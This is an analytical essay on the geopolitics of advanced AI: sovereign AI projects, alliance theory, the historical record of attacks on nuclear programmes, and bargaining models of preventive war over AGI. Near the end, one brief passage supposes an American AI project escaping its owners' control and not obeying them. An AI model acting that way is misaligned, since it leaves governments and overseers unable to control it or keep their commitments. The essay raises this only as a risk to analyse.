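| EU gigafactories, public and private money | About $35 billion | First sites open around mid-2028 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion | Five years |

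Leicht's project would cost about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026. At that rate, those companies would spend as much as the entire gigafactory budget in under three weeks. The rich democracies could raise $500 billion if they were frightened enough, but the EU's budget rules require all its members to agree, and its governments still argue over which country should host the computers.

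Most of these projects still depend on foreign hardware. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money. The Swiss also trained Apertus on Nvidia chips. American export rules also cover some equipment that other countries make with American technology. Washington could therefore do to a sovereign project's chip supply what it did to Fable, though the effect would be slower because a data centre keeps working after its supplier stops delivering.

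Supporters reply that the United States depends on other countries too. American AI needs Dutch machines that print circuits on chips, Korean memory and Japanese materials. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a middle power should look for this kind of leverage in almost any future, because the United States would hesitate to cut off a country it needs. Brookings warns that treating these supplies as weapons would invite a confrontation. Both could be right, since the leverage probably works best while nobody mentions it. It doesn't help countries that make no essential part.

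How much a country loses by using its own weaker model depends on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap stays small, the country loses little. In their "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so Washington has both a reason and the ability to keep the best systems for itself. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes an extreme version, in which automated AI research widens the leader's advantage until nobody can resist the leader. A national model would then preserve a country's language and customs only as long as the leader allowed it.

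That is a serious objection, and the quilt does not resolve it. The fourth view works when an AI is dominant because it is widely used. When the dominance comes from strategic superiority, the view works only for a state that can stay close to the frontier, which at present means China.

### Pressure from the leader and the danger of a race

The leader may try to stop others from building their own AI. Washington leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that cooperate on AI supply chains. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The obvious target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 founding members. But as Brookings points out, the draft doesn't name China, and the wording could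 also cover a purely European and Asian project. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it.

Kazakhstan has joined both groups. It benefits from American and Chinese investment but is in a "very precarious spot", according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report. Countries like Kazakhstan are using two suppliers rather than building a third system, and the American draft shows how a superpower might make them choose between the two.

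More builders could also make AI more dangerous, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model extra competitors usually lead everyone to cut corners on safety. The usual reply is that most sovereign projects aren't in that race. A Swiss model that trails the frontier or a Japanese model for factory robots gives OpenAI no reason to skip a safety test. Leicht's proposed $500 billion project, however, would add a competitor at the frontier, and developers who started late would be tempted to save time on precautions. The project would be safer if it replaced several national attempts, or if its members joined an agreement to slow down.

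Leibo and colleagues would add that leaving everything to one developer is also dangerous, because nobody else could correct its mistakes. Many weaker systems under different owners would limit the damage from any one of them. But that protection depends on the systems being roughly equal in capability. Twenty national models would offer little protection if a single American or Chinese system could defeat them all.

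## Do rivals react to a system's values or to its owner's power?

A government whose own AI would lose to a foreign one has to decide how much to fear the foreign owner. Changing the foreign AI's values won't reassure the government if it considers only what the owner could do, but might if it also considers what the owner wants to do.

A rival's expected loss is *h* × *L*, where *L* is how much the owner could take from it and *h* is the chance that the owner tries. If *L* is 100, a rival that puts *h* at 50% expects to lose 50, and one that puts it at 2% expects to lose 2. The disagreement is about whether a government can rely on a low *h*. If an election or a coup could turn 2% into 50% after the owner's lead has become permanent, a cautious government will ignore today's estimate and plan to lose the full 100.

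The AI's values can also differ from its owner's intentions, since an aggressive government could own a considerate AI. The AI's values lower *h* only if they stop the owner from using the AI against others, and they reassure a rival only if the rival believes they will stop the owner.

### Balance of power and balance of threat

Waltz argues that states side with the weaker coalition because of power alone, so the strongest state's good intentions make no difference. But he added a condition, quoted in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988), that the weaker side must be able to gather enough strength to deter an attack. If no coalition could match a dominant AI, rivals would no longer have Waltz's reason to join the weaker side, even though they would still be afraid.

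Walt thought that power alone wrongly predicted the biggest alliances of the twentieth century. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. In the Second, the United States, Britain and Russia outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet Western Europe allied with the Americans. Each time, countries joined the stronger side because the weaker one seemed more aggressive.

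Walt therefore replaced the balance of power with a balance of threat, which depends on distance, offensive forces and perceived intentions as well as power. Iran in 1946 is one of his examples. Soviet troops had stayed in the north of the country after the British and Americans left. The Iranian government first tried conciliation and brought communists into the cabinet. In October it dismissed them, then moved to retake a province from a rebel government. The United States had offered little beyond advice to rely on the United Nations, and announced a sale of military equipment only after the communists had gone. Iran was resisting the nearby power that threatened it and seeking help from a stronger one far away.

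The two theories lead to different expectations about an AI that is dominant but considerate:

| Situation | If only power matters | If threat matters |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gives the AI more considerate values | Rivals resist as much as before | Rivals resist less, if they believe the change restrains the owner |
| The lead grows under a trusted government | Allies start to protect themselves too | Allies stay close for longer |
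| A hostile government takes over the same AI | Little changes | Allies start to protect themselves, and rivals expect worse |

Walt's theory implies that a dominant power can reassure others, but probably less than his Cold War examples suggest. Western Europeans lived next to the Soviet army and an ocean away from most of the American army, which made American power easier to accept. Distance would not provide the same reassurance about an AI, because it is software. An AI with strategic superiority would also be very well suited to attack. Of Walt's four sources of threat, perceived intentions are the only one the AI's builder could make less threatening without giving up some of its lead.

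Good intentions are also distinct from shared beliefs. In the Middle Eastern alliances that Walt studied, threat mattered more than ideology or foreign aid. By analogy, good evidence that an AI's owner wouldn't attack would reassure a neighbour more than an AI that quoted the neighbour's scriptures. The finding about aid also weakens the third view, that shared benefits will attract allies.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000

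Nuclear programmes are a useful comparison because a state becomes much harder to coerce once it has built a weapon, so its enemies have a reason to act first. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. "Seriously" meant, for example, that a leader had authorised a strike that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

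They found that three things made a state more likely to attack or consider it:

- The two states had a history of violent conflict.
- The state building the programme was highly autocratic.
- The two states had divergent foreign policy interests.

Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict as a predictor of attack, with a standard error of 1.006 (p = 0.005). The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. The coefficient doesn't mean that past violence made an attack 2.8 times as likely. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result.

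Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists several attacks on nuclear facilities. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Other governments planned or considered attacks but did not carry them out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. President Kennedy considered attacking China's programme about a decade after American and Chinese troops had fought in Korea.

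All the attacks on states without nuclear weapons were against non-democracies, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India had also built or considered building nuclear weapons. Some states did seriously plan for attacks on democracies. Egypt considered attacking Israel, and Pakistan considered attacking India in 1984.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. In their 2009 working paper, they present this as a challenge to earlier arguments and conclude that states accept serious consequences when a rival's bomb looks dangerous enough. If that applied to AI, an American threat to retaliate would restrain China less than Delaney assumes.

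Yet some leaders cited such consequences as reasons for holding back. In his chapter, Fuhrmann reports that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because officials expected the military consequences to be too severe. An Indian official explained the decision to spare Kahuta by saying that "the international community would condemn us." George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback." There were so few attacks that a statistical test could easily miss a real deterrent effect. The finding therefore suggests only that retaliation may not deter a frightened state.

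Iran later became a test of the theory. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack less likely than the press implied, chiefly because Iran had never fought an open war with Israel or the United States. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By then Israel and Iran had fired directly at each other twice, in April and October 2024, so the condition missing in 2012 had arguably been met. This makes the attack consistent with the theory but also weakens the theory, because rivals often exchange fire before a bigger attack, and a history of violence may therefore be partly an early stage of the attack it is supposed to predict.

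### Iraq, Algeria and Britain

Fuhrmann compares Iraq with Algeria. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 but left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, even though Algeria may also have wanted the bomb and was one of the last Arab states to consider normal relations with Israel. Fuhrmann argues that Israel treated them differently partly because Iraq had fought it in 1948 and 1973, while Algeria had given some support to Arab forces in 1967 and 1973 but had never fought a major war against Israel. Algeria is also about three times as far from Israel as Iraq is, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intentions. Walt would count both the wars and the distance as affecting how threatening a state appears.

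The other comparison is with Britain. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British facilities in the early 1950s to delay a British bomb. This is true, but it is weak evidence about the role of values, because Britain was at once an ally, a democracy and a country with similar interests. A British bomb also strengthened America's side, so even someone who thinks only power matters would expect Washington to leave it alone.

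Iran's own history is a closer comparison. In 1977, while the Shah's government was building a nuclear power plant, Israel proposed that Iran join it in attacking Iraq's nuclear infrastructure. After the 1979 revolution, Iran became the country whose nuclear programme Israeli leaders most wanted to destroy. The programme eventually became much more advanced, but the change of government had turned a possible partner into an enemy long before that.

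Perceived intentions seem to matter, but it is less clear whether a builder can change them. Osiraq was a French-supplied civilian reactor under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards meant to stop Iraq from using it for weapons. Israel still believed Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium. Fuhrmann explains that a history of conflict erodes trust and leads governments to assume the worst, and that Iraq's hostile statements made this easier. An AI developer that published an admirable model specification would face the same difficulty. The document would reassure friendly governments most, but they were unlikely to attack anyway.

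### Why an AI might be different

Nuclear weapons give most countries that build them roughly the same protection from invasion and ability to threaten terrible damage. If the expected gain in power is similar in every case, it can't explain why rivals attack one nuclear programme and ignore another, so the explanation must be something else, such as past wars or the type of government. The nuclear record is therefore more useful for studying how rivals respond to a state's intentions than how they respond to its power. It also doesn't include a case in which one state was about to dominate all the others.

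Power does affect when rivals act. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports on an analysis of 219 cases, in which the peacetime chance of a preventive attack was about 6% when observers thought a nuclear programme was less than four years from success and 1.9% when they thought it was further away. Serious consideration of an attack was more than fourteen times as likely in the first group. Sobek, Foster and Robison suggest that a nuclear programme shifts future bargaining power slowly, which gives other states a reason and the time to settle old grievances by force before the programme is finished. Hostility may determine which projects a state worries about, with the worry becoming urgent as the builder's capability grows.

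Even the higher figure, 6%, means that rivals usually hold back. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and early 2012, both by Israel, so a few different decisions by the Israeli government would have changed the results considerably.

The countries attacked were also mostly weak. Iraq and Syria couldn't retaliate against Israel as forcefully as the United States or China could against an attacker, and Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis covers only targets without nuclear weapons. In 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking nuclear facilities in China, a stronger target that already had the bomb, but did not. The finding that the threat of retaliation doesn't deter attacks is therefore weak evidence about whether it would deter one on an American or Chinese data centre.

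Finally, having divergent foreign policy interests is not the same as having different moral values. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia supported strikes on Iran's programme, as did Israeli leaders, whose religion and political system he didn't share. Two countries can also agree about right and wrong and still want the same oilfield. Fuhrmann and Kreps's results give a builder reason to look for ways to stop threatening others' interests, but they give little support to the idea that teaching the AI other people's ethics would be enough.

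### Shared values in survey experiments

Survey experiments can vary a country's political system while keeping its power the same. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013), American and British respondents read about a country close to developing nuclear weapons. Those told it was a democracy were substantially less willing to support military strikes than those told that an otherwise identical country was an autocracy, mainly because they found the democracy less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack. The harm they expected to their own country and the chance of failure mattered much less.

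Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, in *Separate but Unequal*, proposed that American respondents don't want to attack a country described as a democracy because they assume it is mostly white.

Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, answered by splitting the effect into two paths. Let *α* be how much the word "democracy" makes people think a country is mostly white, *β* how much that belief changes their support for an attack, and *γ* the effect of democracy through everything else. The total effect is then

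*αβ* + *γ*.

If either *α* or *β* is zero, race explains none of it. To estimate *α*, Tomz and Weeks re-examined an earlier survey in which respondents had described the imaginary country in their own words. None of the hundreds of descriptions mentioned skin colour, and on average fewer than one respondent in 20 used any ethnic or geographic term. When asked directly, people did guess that a democracy was more likely to be white, but the question itself may have suggested the idea. For *β*, Tomz and Weeks used Rathbun and colleagues' own experiments, in which respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country. Democracy still reduced support for an attack when respondents knew the country's racial make-up.

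Tomz and Weeks make the stronger case, so a country's political system can change how threatening the same weapon seems. It is less clear whether this effect extends to the governments that matter most in the AI debate. In a similar experiment in Brazil and China, Brazilians were less willing to attack a democracy, but Chinese respondents made no clear distinction between democracies and other countries once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the attack. In both countries, UN approval mattered more than whether the target was a democracy. Also, none of these respondents was a head of government with access to intelligence reports.

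### How different governments react to the same AI

The best evidence about AI would come from comparing governments that face the same system but have different relations with its owner. If power alone matters, Japan and China should both become more afraid as an American model improves. If threat matters, China should react much more strongly than Japan, and Japan should become alarmed mainly when it stops trusting the United States.

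The American order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models, comes close to such a test. The order did not change the models' abilities or values, yet France and Germany were soon calling for European AI because their view of how Washington might use its control had changed. That fits Walt's theory that states respond to threats better than Waltz's theory that they respond to power. But allies also learned from the order how dependent they were, which is a fact about power, and they did not start treating the United States as an enemy.

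Chinese models offer a rougher comparison. Singapore's national programme built on Alibaba's Qwen, while Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned the public about DeepSeek. Both companies are Chinese, so Chinese power alone doesn't explain the difference. But the models' values also differ. In the CEIAS test, DeepSeek switched to official Chinese positions much more often than Qwen did.

Two future events would be more informative. First, a developer might add a rule that outsiders could check, such as Delaney's ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments, without weakening the model. If China then eased its efforts to catch up or disrupt the project, that would show that intentions matter. Second, a model might become far more capable under the same government and the same specification. If Britain and Japan then began preparing defences against it, that would show that power matters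 even between friendly countries.

Researchers can test public opinion without waiting for either event. They could adapt Tomz and Weeks's design to describe a foreign AI and randomly vary how far ahead it is, its values and whether its owner is an ally, then ask respondents whether they would use it, ban it, pay for a rival or support a cyberattack. Testing governments is harder because their public complaints may not reveal what they fear. A state worried about American power might still complain about American values, since that will win more sympathy abroad. Its spending and the risks it takes are better evidence of what it fears.

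## When would a rival attack rather than wait?

Even a government that badly fears a rival's AI has a reason not to attack, because war destroys lives and wealth on both sides. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that know this still fight.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4. Unequal countries can bargain in the same way. A country with a 20% chance of winning expects 0.1 from a war, so it should accept any share above 0.1. An imbalance of power therefore isn't enough to cause a war, as long as the division reflects it.

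Fearon offered three explanations for why such deals fail. Governments may misjudge each other's strength or determination, partly because each has a reason to bluff. They may be unable to divide what they both want, though Fearon thought this rarely mattered because they can usually trade something else. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides know that one of them will later be strong enough to break the deal.

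Robert Powell developed the last explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A country that is falling behind can get good terms only while it is still strong. The rising country may sincerely promise to honour those terms, but once it is stronger it will want new ones, and no court can hold it to the old ones. Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the rising country can hand over today makes up for what the other will lose later. A decisive AI built within months would be an extreme case of such a shift.

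### A worked example

A leader and a rival are dividing a prize worth 1. They will also divide the future, which is worth 4, making the total 5. The leader's AI will soon give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, after which the rival will get nothing.

If the rival attacks now, it can expect half of both the present and the future, at a cost of 0.1:

0.5 × (1 + 4) − 0.1 = 2.4.

If the rival waits, the leader can give it at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. So the rival attacks even if the leader offers all of it.

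Both sides could do better. Let *s* be the share of the future that the rival could count on if it waited. Waiting is as good as attacking when

1 + 4*s* = 2.4, which gives *s* = 0.35.

The leader would then keep 65% of the future, worth 2.6. If war also destroys 0.1 of value for the leader, fighting is worth only 2.4 to it, so it should gladly give up the other 35%. But the rival has no reason to believe a promise of 35% from a country that will soon be able to break it. Shared control or some other guarantee might make the promise believable, but the leader's good intentions when it signs would not be enough.

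Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1 | Attack |
| The rival's expected share from attacking is 20%, not 50% | 0.9 | 1 | Wait |
| An attack costs 2, not 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |
| The future counts only as much as the present | 0.9 | 1 | Wait |
| The rival is sure of 40% of the future | 2.4 | 2.6 | Wait |

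A cost of 0.1 is only 2% of everything at stake. That might be about right for an untraced cyberattack, but it is far too low for a war between nuclear powers, so the example fits covert sabotage better than open war. It also depends on leaders caring a great deal about the future and believing that AI will decide it.

### Projects that rivals can't see

In the example, the rival knows what the leader is building. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They point out that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power. Most such shifts happen because a government decides to invest in its military, and it can reverse that decision.

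Debs and Monteiro conclude that there is no war if everyone can see a country's decision to build up, because a country that expects its build-up to provoke an attack won't begin building up. Supporters of MAIM rely on similar reasoning.

A country that can hide its build-up may instead hope to finish before anyone notices. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. In the worked example, if the leader has no secret project, the two countries go on sharing everything equally, which is worth 2.5 to the rival. If it has one, the rival gets half of the present and none of the future, which is worth 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth 2.5 − 2*m*, where *m* is the chance of a secret project. If attacking is worth 2.4, the rival does better to attack once *m* exceeds 5%.

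The threshold is so low partly because the leader can't compensate the rival for a project whose existence it denies. A higher cost of attacking raises the threshold, to 25% at a cost of 0.5 and 50% at a cost of 1. At a cost of 2, attacking is never worthwhile.

Debs and Monteiro also apply this theory to the Iraq War. The United States, expecting a quick victory, invaded in 2003 because it believed Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but it found no stockpiles. A threat that works naturally leads to mistakes like this, because if fear of attack stops most countries from arming in secret, many of those that still look suspicious will be innocent.

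Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are doing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage doubts that outside signals alone could reveal whether a country was using its computing power for civilian or military purposes. He suggests "compute accounting", in which a country or company shows inspectors how it used most of its chips, until the unexplained remainder is small enough for others to tolerate. In the example, good accounts would make *m* smaller, but they would have to be very good if an attack has little downside for the attacker and the threshold is 5%.

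Secrecy also has innocent causes. A company might hide a new training method from its competitors, and a foreign intelligence service could mistake that for preparing to seek dominance.

Debs and Monteiro's reassuring result is also hard to apply to AI because it covers governments that choose whether to arm. Much of the progress in AI comes from companies looking for customers, which is closer to ordinary economic growth. A government under threat can cancel a missile programme, but would find it much harder to halt an industry that its economy depends on. Debs and Monteiro note that scholars regard a large, rapid shift in power caused by growth as enough to start a preventive war. A visible AI boom could therefore provoke an attack, which a visible weapons programme usually doesn't.

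### Why coming second might not be a catastrophe

The rival in the example attacks because waiting leaves it with nothing. Fearon doubts that a nuclear power would ever be in that position. In his essay for the same collection, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most kinds of mental work roughly as well as people can, is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. His use of the term includes superintelligence.

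Nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has far more wealth and warheads, but this hasn't made North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon therefore sees no reason why faster economic growth from AI would achieve much more.

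To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks either would be hard to achieve with AI.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test in advance. The defender could make it harder by using decoys or moving at random, since even a superintelligence can't predict a coin toss it has no information about. Fearon adds that if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to lakes, such as Lake Superior for the United States and Lake Baikal for Russia.

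A perfect missile defence would have to stop weapons that change course unpredictably and weapons that aren't missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, the threat of nuclear retaliation makes an open attack much worse for the rival in the worked example, and a surviving arsenal lets the rival keep some share of the future if it waits. A Chinese government that expected to keep its territory and stay in power might consider that share worth more than 35%. It might think differently if it also cared about Taiwan or its influence abroad, since Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize less vital territory, even from a nuclear power.

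His argument doesn't apply to countries that have no nuclear weapons and no ally to defend them. They have the most to fear from a dominant AI but are the least able to attack its owner.

Another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), similarly assumes that the country that loses the race to AGI still receives a positive payoff, because it can adopt the technology later. It models two countries that each choose between normal development and a faster, riskier approach, with exactly one getting AGI first. Both tend to speed up if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. Otherwise, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race. Neither country can attack the other in this model, and a positive payoff for second place would give them less reason to. Believers in a decisive strategic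 advantage would say that the payoff for second place is close to zero or negative.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think Fearon is too quick to dismiss what he can't picture. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. People who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

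Fearon compares arguments in which AI can have any power consistent with physics to Calvinball, a game from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If AI might do anything, he says, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a good reply to people who want to race, but it is less reassuring about war, because a frightened government could accept his reasoning and attack its rival's data centres first.

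His technical case against a perfect first strike is strong, but he thinks countries would need to add decoys, disperse their weapons or build new ones to preserve deterrence. He accepts that this arms race would have its own dangers. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, similarly expects countries to adopt high-risk strategies if AI threatens their ability to strike back. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack first.

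### When the leader attacks

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND applied the theory of preventive war directly to AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), they examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, they identify four main variables:

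- what kind of shift in power the country expects
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- how much those attacks would cost
- whether the country thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway, including conflict over extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

The first three correspond roughly to numbers in the worked example. The last is about the rival's intentions, and is one more reason to doubt that governments respond only to power.

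Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to build AGI to keep its lead. The danger is smaller if AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, because countries that fall behind have time to catch up. Leaders might gamble on an attack if they believed they were about to be at the mercy of an enemy committed to destroying them, and that they could prevent this without a general war.

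Their low estimate is compatible with Delaney's 60% chance that China would act if it expected to lose nearly all its power. Delaney's estimate is higher because it covers sabotage as well as war and assumes that China already has the fear that makes action likely.

Their most surprising conclusion is that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The leading country may therefore be a greater danger to the trailing country than the reverse.

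A variation on the worked example shows why this could happen. Suppose the leader already has a powerful AI and could expect 80% of everything if it attacked a rival that was catching up. At a cost of 0.1, the attack is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 = 3.9. If the leader waits, the rival catches up and takes half of the future. Even if the rival gives up all of the present prize in the meantime, waiting is worth only 1 + 2 = 3, so the leader attacks. Without the military advantage from its AI, the leader could expect only half of everything from an attack. That would be worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4, so it would wait.

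One close historical parallel is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own bomb. But the American arsenal was small at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. An AI that made an attack likely to succeed with few losses would make attacking more tempting.

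This complicates the advice that an excluded state should build its own AI. A national chatbot or a model for factory robots doesn't threaten anyone's monopoly, but a project that is about to match the leader might, so a state could be in the most danger just before it stopped being dependent.

Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading out and hardening data centres so that attacks are less likely to work, which is the opposite of what supporters of MAIM want. The table above suggests that hardening would make a preventive attack less tempting.

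### Does uncertainty make an attack more likely?

In the worked example, both countries know exactly how power will shift. Real governments would have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and they would keep revising their estimates. *Peaceful Uncertainty* builds this uncertainty into a model of war and finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the usual models predict.

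Uncertainty about AI could keep a government from attacking. Suppose the leader offers the rival all of the present prize, and the two would share the future equally if the AI turned out to be less powerful than expected. If *u* is the chance that the AI is decisive, waiting is worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 × (1 − *u*), or 3 − 2*u*. Attacking is worth 2.4, so it is better only if *u* is above 30%. A government that thinks decisive AI is possible but unlikely should take the offer.

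The difference between 30% here and 5% for a secret project comes from the leader's ability to pay. Uncertainty about what AI can do is much less dangerous when the two governments can bargain openly.

Sarah Kreps, who worked on the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, nevertheless sees uncertainty as the main danger. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, she argues that a long period before AGI would encourage miscalculation, because nobody would know what rivals had or intended. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because countries would form similar expectations sooner. Brundage disagrees because speed encourages developers to neglect safety and security. The bargaining theory gives another reason to find her case for speed weaker than her case for openness. Fast progress would shorten the period of confusion, but it would also make the shift in power more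 abrupt, and abrupt shifts make deals hard to keep.

Uncertainty about intentions can also favour peace. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state is hostile. If the declining state always rewarded friendly gestures with full trust, a hostile rising state would make them too. Limited containment, short of war, reduces the reward for pretending, so friendly gestures become better evidence of friendly aims and can be convincing enough to prevent a war even when a large shift in power is coming. In this model, a preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows the two sides' goals are incompatible.

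On that account, a dominant AI's values could matter a great deal to whether a rival attacks. If the AI were openly devoted to ending Communist Party rule, Beijing would know that their goals were incompatible. Beijing could respond to an owner whose aims were unclear by testing them and taking limited countermeasures, such as restricting exports or funding domestic laboratories. But the result holds only if the declining state can learn enough about the rising one in time, and it might not have time if AI leapt ahead suddenly.

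No model of this kind can predict exactly which rivals will fight. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) points out that the conditions thought to cause war must also exist among states that stay at peace. If some visible sign always distinguished the rivals that would fight, governments would notice it too and adjust their bargaining. Theories of war can identify dangerous situations, but much of what decides the outcome is unpredictable, even to the governments involved.

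### What leaders seem to believe

Karl Mueller of RAND argues, in the same volume as Fearon, that the decision to attack depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, a government that thinks its rival is close to being able to launch one may act to prevent it. Clark sees a dilemma for AI policy experts, who may make preventive attacks more likely if they convince leaders that AGI will transform the world.

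Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a preventive war over AI seems unlikely for now. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research. The risk of war could rise quickly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and it might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a crisis.

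Donald Trump's public statements suggest that he attaches great importance to the race. In September 2026, he said that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead. But Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing. A government that expected AI to decide nations' futures within a few years would be very unlikely to let its main rival buy the hardware. Trump may sincerely want to win but think of AI as an industry rather than as a weapon that would end all competition.

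China's public behaviour also doesn't suggest that it is desperate to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. This is only moderately reassuring, because a secret project would be hard to detect, and China might start racing if it came to believe that America was already racing.

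There are some signs that China is interested in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about it, but such talk doesn't show that the leadership has decided to build it.

A government may fear defeat by another country, but it may also fear losing control of AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) shows why the difference could matter. In its simplest model of the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the competition worse, but including dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or an AI with the wrong goals, can create conditions for cooperation.

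That works only if both governments take the shared danger seriously, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about alignment. If Beijing expected an American project to escape control and Washington refused to stop it, promising Beijing 35% of the future, or even all of it, would not help keep the peace, because Washington couldn't keep that promise if the AI didn't obey it.

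## What attacks and sabotage have achieved

An attack usually delays a weapons programme but rarely ends it for good. The value of the delay depends on what the target does next and whether the attack starts a bigger war. The evidence from nuclear programmes spans more than 80 years.

### The heavy-water plant in Norway

During the Second World War, German physicists needed heavy water, a rare form of water, for an experimental reactor. Almost all of it came from one plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in November 1942. Norwegian commandos wrecked its equipment three months later, but the Germans had it working again within months. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant, which again set production back by only a few months, as Fuhrmann describes. The Germans then tried to ship heavy water and equipment out of Norway, but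 in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

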